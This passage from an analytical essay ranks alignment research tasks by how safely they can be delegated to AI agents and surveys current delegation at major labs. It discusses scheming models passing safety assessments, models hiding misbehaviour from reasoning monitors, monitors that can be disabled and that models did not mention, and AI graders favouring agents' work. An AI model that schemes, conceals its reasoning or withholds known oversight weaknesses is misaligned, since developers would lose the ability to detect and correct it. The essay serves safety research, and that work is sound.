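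Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared this system with a simpler one given the same computing time, and no outsiders have reviewed its papers. Their judges also need to be evaluated. The boldness judge scored proposals about 12 points lower than the other two judges did, and it is not yet clear whether few proposals were bold or the judge was too harsh.

The design limits the damage from a bad choice. Each call has a fixed budget and a fixed duration, so a panel that funds ten useless projects loses only that money. An agent that controlled the whole pool, or wrote the calls as well as judging the replies, would have no such limit. Bowkis and colleagues expect people in a heavily automated programme to act much like a funding body, setting the general direction and dividing the resources. People would keep the authority, but that protects them only if they also hear from someone other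 than the agents they fund.

A research agenda is completely reversible while it is only a document. Once people have followed it, a lab can move the money elsewhere but cannot recover the time. Larger choices are also much harder to check. Researchers can tell from a score whether an experiment was worth running, and they can test a method with a few months of work, but they have no way to check whether a field has chosen the right problems. An AI that only gives advice needs access to little more than published papers. An AI with the authority to decide needs control over budgets and computing time, which people can grant in small amounts and for limited periods.

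Agents can choose their own next experiments now, within a fixed budget. Their ideas for methods are worth testing in small trials, since expert opinion is a poor guide to whether an untested idea will work. AI can also suggest more problems for a field to consider, but people in several independent organisations should decide which ones to fund and keep control of the money. The argument for delegating agenda setting last is sound for control over funding, but much weaker for advice on what to research.

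## Weighing the evidence that a model is safe

Before a developer releases a model, someone has to combine the experiments, audits, test scores and interpretability findings into one judgement of whether the model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues call this judgement the overall safety assessment, and define it as an estimate of the probability that a new model is not scheming, given all the evidence. It might take the form of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe), a risk report, or just one person's opinion. The estimate has to be calibrated as well as reassuring, so that among 100 models that each receive a 1 percent chance of scheming, about one is a schemer.

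Weighing the evidence that a model is safe draws on all the other research tasks. A weak study does limited harm if stronger ones outweigh it, but there may be no later step to catch a mistake in the assessment itself. Bowkis and colleagues describe a programme in which each generation of AI agents that passes its assessment joins the workforce and helps to assess the next. If each assessment had a 2 percent chance of passing a schemer, the chance of at least one such mistake over five generations would be nearly 10 percent. Every assessment after the mistake would depend partly on a schemer's work.

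### How honest agents could produce a misleading assessment

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that research could look convincing but be wrong, leading a developer to release a scheming model in the belief that it is safe. This could happen even if the agents doing the research are not scheming and are honestly trying their best. Bowkis and colleagues set aside sabotage, as well as the possibility that people and agents fail to find any way to align the next model, since the developers would then know that they had failed.

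Since the most direct test of an advanced model's alignment is unsafe, researchers measure proxies, such as how often the model lies in a test. Someone then has to judge how much can be inferred from each result about the model being considered for release. For example, experts can reasonably disagree about whether a lie detector that works on a small model trained to lie would also work on a large model that learned to lie by itself.

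Errors in these judgements tend to occur together, because studies share assumptions, agents share weights and human reviewers share biases. Anyone who combines the results without allowing for this will be too confident, even if every study is right about what it measured. The developer may then release the model before later work exposes the mistake.

That last step is much stronger for the superintelligence Bowkis and colleagues have in mind than for today's models. A developer can still withdraw a current model or introduce it in stages. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic first used Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, only in parts of the company with better controls. Stages like these can expose ordinary faults, but a scheming model might behave well until it had wider access.

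### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers make systematic errors too, so the argument needs reasons to expect worse from AI. Bowkis and colleagues give five. The most general is that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. If an agent makes 100 mistakes in a body of work and a reviewer can recognise 80 of them, training that eliminates those 80 leaves 20 that the reviewer can't recognise. The reviewer then finds no mistakes and may start checking less carefully.

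Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't, like the test file whose name gave away the test, and reviewers don't think to look for them. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Agents can also produce far more research than people can. Ten papers form 45 pairs that might share a flaw, while 200 papers form 19,900, and a reviewer with 200 papers has less time for each. Aligning a superintelligence may also depend on concepts that people can't follow, in which case no human reviewer could find an error in the solution.

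These are mostly predictions. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch, and human researchers also learn to write what reviewers will approve. But volume is already a problem. According to Mowshowitz, AI monitors check much of what Anthropic's models do inside the company, and staff read only about 50 of the resulting transcripts a week.

### Ten studies with one shared assumption

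A calculation shows how much it matters whether studies tend to miss the same schemers. A developer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model is a schemer. Ten studies test the model for scheming and find none. Each study had a 50 percent chance of missing a schemer and no chance of a false alarm.

If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss a schemer is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A model that isn't scheming would pass all ten for certain. The probability that this model is a schemer therefore falls to

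(1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024) ≈ 0.1 percent

Now let all ten studies depend on one assumption, for instance that the model cannot tell a test from real use. There is a 10 percent chance that the assumption is false, and if it is, all ten studies would miss a schemer. The chance that they all miss one becomes

0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

and the probability of scheming is 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9 percent. A reviewer who checked the studies one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them, yet the model is more than 90 times as likely to be a schemer as the first calculation suggested. The table gives the remaining probability of scheming, in percent, for different numbers of studies.

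| Studies, all finding nothing | Independent studies | 10% chance that a shared assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 35 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 9.1 |

After the first few studies, more of the same kind barely lower the probability of scheming. If q is the chance that the assumption is false, that probability cannot fall below q / (1 + q), however many studies the developer adds. To bring it under 1 percent with ten studies, the developer would have to be more than 99 percent sure of the assumption.

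Real assessments contain assumptions like this. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to misbehave without showing it in their written reasoning or actions. As Mowshowitz points out, the report concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Much of the evidence for it comes from tests, and a model with such capabilities might recognise that it was being tested. Readings of the models' activations offer some reassurance.

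A single fault in training can also weaken many findings at once. Anthropic disclosed in the same report that it had accidentally let models' written reasoning influence their rewards, which can teach a model to make its reasoning look good. Mowshowitz reports that this affected an estimated 5.1 percent of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic believes it made that model substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning. Any study that relied on reading the model's reasoning would have lost some of its value.

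### Replies to the argument

One reply is that people who assess models make the same mistakes, and there is good evidence that they do. In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, which rested mainly on the survey of 16 employees.

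The February report also missed a gap in Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters had not been running on platforms that about 50,000 contractors used. In August, Anthropic changed its February rating from very low to low. These failures show that human assessments need outside checks. They would justify handing the task to AI only if AI did it better, and no published comparison seems to show that it does.

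Researchers can also look for evidence that depends on different assumptions. In the ten-study example, five studies could test the model's behaviour and five could examine its activations. If each group depends on its own assumption, with a 10 percent chance of being false, the probability of scheming falls from 9 percent to 1.6 percent. This is the most practical of the replies, but it works only for assumptions that someone has noticed. A 2 percent chance of some further problem that would invalidate all ten studies raises the figure to 3.5 percent. An agent could select or condense the most important studies, which would leave fewer connections to consider, but people would then depend on its choice of what to keep.

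For connections that researchers do know about, Bowkis and colleagues suggest Bayesian belief networks, which Bloomfield and Rushby proposed for safety cases in 2020. A belief network is a diagram with a point for each claim or assumption and arrows showing which ones depend on which. A program uses the network to calculate the combined probability. In the example, arrows would run from the shared assumption to all ten studies, and the program would give 9 percent.

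The result depends almost entirely on the 10 percent, which is someone's estimate. An expert who put the chance of a false assumption at 1 percent would get 1.1 percent, and one who put it at 30 percent would get 23 percent. Checking studies in pairs can also miss a connection among three or more. Suppose three studies each have an even chance of being unsound, the first two are independent, and the third is unsound exactly when the first two are both sound or both unsound. Every pair looks independent, which suggests a 1 in 8 chance that all three are unsound, but the true chance is 1 in 4. Connections can also change suddenly. If a model learned to influence its own training, every study that had ruled this out would become unreliable at the same time.

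Other researchers hope to split the judgement into easier parts. In debate, for example, two AI agents argue about a claim and a person judges only a step on which they disagree. Bowkis and colleagues think this may help but see two obstacles. Some of the parts would still be hard to judge, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the new one. Existing methods also assume that the parts are easy to recombine. Debate treats a claim as a series of deductions, which is sound if every step is, whereas a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another. A person could correctly judge how often each of the ten studies misses a schemer and multiply the answers to get 0.1 percent, which would be wrong if the studies tend to miss the same schemers.

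Developers could instead train agents on similar questions with known answers. For example, they might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it also gets better at designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests do not measure honesty, this training may teach the agent nothing useful.

It would help to know how well agents and people now do this kind of work. Bowkis and colleagues propose having agents forecast events that depend on one another, and having one team hide errors in a collection of papers for another team to find. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* suggests giving safety researchers faulty AI outputs without warning them, to see whether they notice the flaws, though its author thinks the design mostly doesn't work in its current form.

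### Who writes and signs the risk reports

At Anthropic, people still write these assessments and take responsibility for them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, four named authors judged the risk to be very low (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Two of their colleagues reviewed the report, as did METR, and both reviews accepted the judgment but doubted some of the argument and evidence.

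Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now requires a risk report every three to six months. In-house experts draft each report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether it is adequate and approve it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, but they need approval from both only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with other developers' models.

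AI gathers much of the evidence. After Anthropic discovered the gap in its biological safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5 searched everything the contractors had typed and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The Next Web reports that all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 random red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Probably nobody read any dangerous conversations that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

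Anthropic used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed one of the four incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during hacking tests. It overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which was discovered only when Anthropic was assembling files for METR.

AI also reviews drafts. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 included comments from Mythos Preview. For the August risk report, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes. Mythos 5 began by acknowledging its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the draft candid and largely faithful, but judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also pointed out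 that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report without addressing them in more detail.

This review was useful, and no person could have compared the draft with so many records in 24 minutes. But it mainly tested whether the draft matched the records. If the records share a false assumption, a report that matches them will repeat it, and the reviewing model may share it too.

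Anthropic expects AI to eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment. Its policy calls for very high standards of evidence at that point, because AI systems might have manipulated the findings. The policy requires an outside review only if a report both covers a model that can automate or greatly speed up AI research and has redactions that hide important information. The trust can request a review at any time, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report.

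An assessment is easy to revise on paper, but Anthropic corrected its February rating about six months late, and the models had been in use all that time. People can check most of the facts in an assessment, but not its final probability, because one model behaving well doesn't show whether its risk was 1 percent or 10 percent. Verbal ratings are even harder to check, and Mowshowitz complains that "low" and "very low" have no strict definition.

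An AI reviewer needs only permission to read, but what it reads may be sensitive. Mowshowitz notes that there are simple ways to disable some of Anthropic's monitoring, and that when the company asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, they did not mention these methods. A scheming reviewer might learn about them from the internal records.

Developers can already use AI to compare a draft with the evidence behind it and to argue for the opposite verdict. They should give each reviewing model only the records it needs, and at least one of these models should come from another company. People should decide what the combined evidence means and sign the result. Someone outside the company should review it before any release that would be hard to undo.

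## How the tasks compare

A researcher can easily delete a badly trained test model, but a developer who releases a model because of a wrong safety assessment cannot undo what it does to users. The table rates all seven tasks from 1 to 3 on reversibility, checkability and access, where 3 is safest. A 3 for access means that the agent needs very little access. The ratings are rough judgements that assume a lab hands over the whole task.

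| Task | Reversibility | Checkability | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | 3: test models are disposable | 3: scores and held-out tests | 2: a sandbox and small models |
| Reviewing the literature | 3: easy until someone acts on it | 2: citations yes, omissions no | 3: published papers |
| Labelling features | 3: easy during exploration | 2: one label yes, a million no | 2: restricted tools |
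| Building evaluations | 2: costly after training or release | 2: code yes, coverage no | 2: the model under test |
| Red-teaming and auditing | 1: outside attacks are permanent | 2: findings yes, clean reports no | 1: sometimes live networks |
| Setting research agendas | 2: money can move, time is lost | 1: no test for a field's problems | 3: published papers, if only advising |
| Assessing overall safety | 1: a release may depend on it | 1: no test for the final probability | 2: sensitive records |

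### Expected harm: an illustration

A simple model shows how these properties work together:

expected harm = chance of an error × chance that it goes unnoticed × damage before correction

The damage is ρk, the harm per day times the number of days until someone corrects the error. Better checks lower the chance that an error goes unnoticed. Reversibility and limits on what an agent can reach lower the damage.

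The next table applies the model to a literature review for one experiment and to an evaluation that informs a release decision. The numbers are invented.

| | Literature review | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious error | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that it goes unnoticed | 70% | 70% |
| Damage before correction | $5,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected harm | $1,400 | $70,000 |

The evaluation is one-eighth as likely to contain a serious error but has 50 times the expected harm. Only the 70 percent figure has any supporting evidence. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that peer reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers inserted into manuscripts.

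Reviewers would have to catch 98.6 percent of the errors to bring the evaluation's expected harm down to $1,400 by checking alone. Adding AI reviewers may help less than it seems, because they may miss the same errors. If nine reviewers each missed 70 percent of errors independently, all nine would miss only 4 percent. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine model judges that shared so many errors that it was worth about two independent votes, and two independent reviewers with the same miss rate would both miss 49 percent. The developer could also reduce the expected harm to $1,400 by releasing the model in stages, if that limited the damage to $40,000.

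Reviewers also need to see how the work was done. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports an audit test in which detection accuracy was 53.7 percent with the manuscript alone and 81.5 percent with workflow records. The checkability ratings above therefore assume that developers keep the agents' code and logs.

### Which positions depend on the weights

Nobody has measured error rates, detection rates and damage for all seven tasks, so this comparison uses the ratings instead. The table ranks the tasks by total score, first with equal weights and then with one criterion weighted three times as heavily as each of the others. An equals sign marks a tie.

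| Task | Equal weights | Reversibility first | Checkability first | Access first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | 1= | 1= | 1 | 2= |
| Reviewing the literature | 1= | 1= | 2 | 1 |
| Labelling features | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Building evaluations | 4= | 4= | 4 | 5 |
| Red-teaming and auditing | 6= | 6= | 5= | 7 |
| Setting research agendas | 4= | 4= | 5= | 2= |
| Assessing overall safety | 6= | 6= | 7 | 6 |

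Experiments and literature reviews always rank first or second, and the overall safety assessment always ranks sixth or seventh. The rank of agenda setting varies most, because an AI adviser needs almost no access but nobody can check its largest choices.

Access probably deserves the least weight. A developer can reduce it by design, for example by confining an auditor to a text channel, but has no similar way to make a field's choice of problems checkable. That argues for putting red-teaming ahead of agenda setting and gives this order for whole tasks:

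1. running experiments
2. reviewing the literature
3. labelling features
4. building evaluations
5. red-teaming and auditing
6. setting research agendas
7. assessing overall safety

The case for putting the first three ahead of the last is strong, and the case for putting evaluations between them is moderate. The order within the first three is close to a guess, since one extra point for labelling would make them all equal. The order of red-teaming and agenda setting is also uncertain, and would reverse if a lab gave its auditors open internet access while its agenda-setting agents only gave advice.

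### A review that ends in a release

A task is as high-stakes as the decisions that use its output. The literature review in the illustration could waste only $5,000 because only one experiment depended on it. Suppose instead that an agent reviews research on measuring whether models admit their mistakes, and misses a paper showing that a popular grading prompt accepts vague answers as honest. If a specialist notices the omission that week, adding the paper takes an hour.

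A month later, another agent uses the grading prompt in a new evaluation. Correcting the error now takes two days, because it means rewriting the grader and rescoring saved transcripts. In the fourth month, agents train the developer's next model to do well on the evaluation, and the model learns to be vague about its mistakes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that flaws which reach a trained model are costly to fix, because the developer has to retrain the model, and may not be detectable.

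In the sixth month, the overall safety assessment cites the improved score as evidence of honesty, and the developer releases the model. The people who sign the assessment may never have heard of the review. They could check the evaluation's code and reproduce the score without finding anything wrong.

The expected harm from the same omission in the review depends on how likely it is to reach a release. Suppose an unnoticed error in the review has a 1 percent chance of reaching a release and doing $2 million of damage. The average damage from such an error then rises from $5,000 to about $25,000, and the expected harm rises from $1,400 to about $7,000. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected harm is about $57,000, not far below that of the evaluation.

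Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to grow once agents both write alignment metrics and optimise against them. Developers should therefore rate a task by the most serious decision that will depend on its output, and rate the task again when someone finds a new use for that output.

### Ranking the parts of each task

A single task may include work that differs greatly in risk, but ranking whole tasks gives all of that work one position. Red-teaming ranks low partly because some of it needs live networks. But an agent that looks for failures through a text channel, while people replay what it finds, would score 3 on every criterion. The next table splits each task into a safer part and a riskier part and gives each part's total out of nine.

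| Task | Safer part | Total | Riskier part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Searching for methods on test models | 8 | Clearing a method for a release model | 5 |
| Literature | Finding and summarising single papers | 9 | Judging how far the papers really agree | 6 |
| Labelling | Suggesting features to investigate | 8 | Ruling out a hidden goal | 4 |
| Evaluations | Writing scenarios | 8 | Approving changes to the scoring code | 5 |
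| Red-teaming | Finding failures through a text channel | 9 | Declaring a model free of hidden faults | 5 |
| Agendas | Choosing the next experiment | 8 | Controlling a field's funding | 3 |
| Overall safety | Comparing a draft with the records | 8 | Setting the final probability | 4 |

Every safer part scores at least 8, and every riskier part scores 6 or less. The two parts of a task are 3 to 5 points apart, while the best and worst whole tasks are only 4 apart. Each task was split to separate easy work from hard, so some gap was inevitable, but scoring the parts separately still changes decisions. A developer who followed the whole-task order would keep AI out of safety assessments until the end, and would lose a quick, useful check of whether a draft matches the company's records. That developer might also let agents clear a new training method for release, because experiments rank first.

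However, even the safer parts require judgement, so they can't be cleanly separated from the riskier ones. For example, an agent that compares a draft with company records has to decide which discrepancies are worth mentioning.

Someone also has to direct the parts and put them together. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a randomised study in which 103 teams assessed whether research results were reproducible. Teams without AI scored 94 percent, teams with AI assistance 91 percent, and AI-led teams about 37 percent. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that an AI that can help with a task can't necessarily lead it.

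### Checkable work that nobody checks

Splitting tasks creates more points that people have to check, and they may not have time. If a careful reader catches 95 percent of errors and people read all the work, 5 percent of errors go unnoticed. If agents then produce five times as much and the same people can read only a fifth of it, 81 percent go unnoticed. The expected harm of each output is about 16 times as high, even though the work is just as checkable as before.

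*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar strain on reviewers at a software company that had set out to double its engineers' output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. By those figures, the number of changes without a human comment roughly quadrupled.

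The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, so the company saw no sudden drop in quality. He et al. caution that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. This result is also less reassuring for research than for software, because a missing paper or an overconfident conclusion may never cause a visible failure.

In a study of open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026. The fall was larger for code with signs of AI use, but comments on other code fell too. Some of the fall may have happened because the code got longer, rather than because reviewers read it less carefully.

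Reviewers also tire. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's requests to run commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked it 13.6 percent of the time, and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

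Anthropic published these figures to support making the classifier the default, and researchers might be more careful than the testers, who were not protecting their own work. But Anthropic also found that Claude Code's users reject only 3 percent of individual requests, compared with 39 percent of plans submitted for approval. Users may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with hundreds of small ones. Developers could let software screen routine steps and have people step in when an output is put to a more serious use, such as when a review becomes the basis of an evaluation.

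Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the people responsible still understand the work. An auditor would choose a piece of research at short notice and ask its human contributors to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, any release that depended on that research would have to wait. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. No one has tried this in practice, but it could reveal that approvals have become a formality before a faulty result exposes the problem.

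### Orders based on speed and usefulness

Published orderings mostly ask which research AI can do soonest, or where its help would achieve most. David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sorts alignment research into four categories, from the soonest automated to the last:

- A: carrying out a clear specification, such as running a set of benchmarks or training a sparse autoencoder
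- B: open-ended technical work, such as interpreting the autoencoder's features or designing a new evaluation
- C: turning a vague concern into a precise question, such as defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it
- D: strategic judgement, including setting agendas and combining evidence on how far to trust a model

Africa bases the categories on how easily people can verify the output, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many fields the work combines. In March 2026, he expected AI to do nearly all the work in category A within 6 to 12 months, but did not expect it to take over much of the judgement in C and D within 18 months. He acknowledged that the quantitative evidence on C was limited.

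Africa's categories agree with the order above at both ends, because work that people can verify with little effort is both easier to automate and safer to delegate. His categories also support splitting tasks, since work on the same autoencoder falls into both A and B. But none of his five properties measures how much damage an error can do. Running a benchmark suite belongs in A whether a student wants to compare two small models or a developer is about to release a model, although a mistake in the second case could be far more harmful.

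The forum post *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* is more concerned with which research deserves a large amount of AI labour. It suggests asking five questions about a research direction:

- How easily can work look like progress without being progress?
- How much of it can agents do in parallel?
- How easily can people find short sub-problems?
- How quickly would it help to align superintelligence?
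- How easily could outsiders persuade AI companies to pursue it?

Only the question about false progress directly concerns safety. The post's example is interpretability research from a few years ago. A method might explain 40 to 60 percent of a model's behaviour and look impressive, while the part that mattered might appear only at 99 percent or beyond. The expected-harm formula leaves out this problem because it counts only errors, and a lab could spend a year on accurate results that make no model safer. A research direction can also do well on all five questions and still include a step that people should keep for themselves, such as approving a release.

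*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will make most areas of capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for safety research. The post rates five areas of each kind from 1 to 10 on seven weighted factors, combining its author's judgements with those of three AI models. A higher rating means AI is expected to speed up the area sooner. Capabilities research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21.

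Much of the gap comes from feedback quality, where capabilities research averages 7.5 and safety research 3.4. Without that factor, the overall averages would be almost equal, at 6.0 and 5.9. The author spent about a week on the forecast and is unsure of the weights, and thinks later work should study specific tasks instead of whole areas. One commenter objected that feedback on capabilities will slow down as models improve, because testing an AI on week-long tasks is slow. The commenter added that many areas of alignment research could still use tasks lasting minutes or hours.

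Evaluations of dangerous capabilities come first among the safety areas in the forecast, at 5.93, although building evaluations ranks only fourth in the order above. AI may speed up this work early because much of it is engineering, but developers use the results to decide on releases. Another commenter suggested adding a factor for whether mediocre or false outputs do damage. The author agreed it was important but left it out of the model.

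If the forecast is right, following the safest order is also risky, because alignment research could fall behind while people check each step. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin argues that what matters is whether researchers solve alignment for a given level of capability before models reach it. A developer with little time might therefore delegate a riskier task early if the results could prevent a greater harm, and assign its best reviewers to that task.

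## What developers hand over today

Developers already delegate research to AI, although there is no agreed order for handing over tasks. Most of the figures they publish don't separate alignment research from other AI research, but they are still a useful guide because alignment researchers' daily work is much like their colleagues'.

OpenAI has published the most detail, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and a follow-up in November. Before June, the agents in its research organisation worked less in total than the people did. In mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as three days of research output, but the figure measures time worked, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full day to it.

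The only figure for alignment is about human researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the effort OpenAI's researchers directed to safety and alignment grew by 77 percent between January and September, partly because of new hires and transfers. The figure does not measure how much of that work agents did.

### Six phases of research

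OpenAI sorted its agents' work using a classification from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The classification divides AI research and development into six phases. The examples from alignment research are illustrative.

| Phase | What it covers | Example from alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing to study hidden goals |
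| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Proposing a way to reduce sycophancy |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing an evaluation's grader |
| Run | Training, evaluations, hardware, serving models | Testing ten models with the evaluation |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Working out why two models' scores differ |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing up the result |

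OpenAI reports that agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, when they mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. Technical help and monitoring of training runs increased notably. High-level planning remains a "minimal fraction" of what agents produce.

The classification counts tokens, so it measures the volume of text, not its importance. Suppose an agent writes a 3,000-token research plan, and other agents then write three million tokens of code to carry it out. Planning would be about 0.1 percent of the total, even though the plan determined what code the agents wrote. The count also covers only coding agents, so it may miss researchers' conversations with ordinary chatbots about next year's priorities. AI may therefore influence planning more than the figures suggest.

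The change in technical help is easier to see. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they asked more questions instead.

Spending has risen quickly too. At list prices, the median researcher's daily AI use rose from more than $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, and use at the 90th percentile rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds a similar rate of growth. OpenAI notes that part of the increase may come from researchers switching to more expensive models rather than delegating more work.

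### How often agents succeed

The November report estimates how often agents completed a task without human intervention. It groups tasks by how long they would take a person, regardless of how long the agent took.

| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those involving writing code to serve models to users.

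People often have to step in when a task is long. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one intervention. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These statements are compatible because an intern can finish a long task with help, so a system that meets this definition may still need a researcher's attention throughout the day.

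For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded. If the classifier ran on an OpenAI model, it may have shared the agents' blind spots or favoured their work, as other AI graders do. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point from fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes makes the results a poor guide to tasks that are hard to judge. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, 60 of which have a clear outcome. If they succeed at 30 of those 60, the published success rate would be 50 percent. If they also succeed at eight of the other 40, the true rate would be 38 percent. Much of the alignment work that is hardest to judge would be among the excluded tasks.

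OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, so the success rates in the two reports can't be combined into one trend. It also warns that researchers may have changed what they hand over. Suppose agents always succeed at 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of serving-code tasks, and researchers delegate nothing else. If monitoring grows from 5 to 40 percent of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from about 28 to 47 percent, even though the agents haven't improved at either. The overall rate could also fall while agents improve, if researchers trust them more and give them harder problems. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this uncertainty.

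Agents also seem to manage much shorter tasks at work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) looks at the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data for matching models, and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can score. Part of the gap may also arise because some of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible for anyone.

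### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind was more cautious in October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

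Agents made the remaining 12 percent or so of changes alone. That figure isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 46 percent, because OpenAI counts research tasks of a certain length that people chose to give to agents, while Google counts code changes and might treat a single instruction from an engineer as steering. Google's figures do show that an AI can write most of the code without anyone delegating the work to it.

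In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Here the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models, although it usually suggests AI building its successors with little human help. His claim is compatible with the October report if the help was useful but had not yet sped up the whole process by much.

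Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the computing used to develop the next Gemini models. Epoch AI's classification would put allocating computing under "decide", the phase in which OpenAI's agents seem to do the least. How much this matters depends on whether the agents only divide a fixed budget among their own experiments or also divide computing between research teams.

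Anthropic has published many examples of delegated alignment research, including agents that train out faults, repair evaluations and check a draft risk report, but it does not seem to have published how its safety teams divide their work between people and agents. The best outside evidence is about the overall pace of its research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation in which METR studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

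The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

Even an exact measure of speed would not reveal which tasks Anthropic delegates. In a simple model, agents do a fraction f of the work in no time and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then goes faster by a factor of

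1 / (1 − f)

If agents do half the work, the pace doubles. That half could be only code and routine experiments, with people still making every important decision, or it could include much of the planning.

### Stakes or convenience

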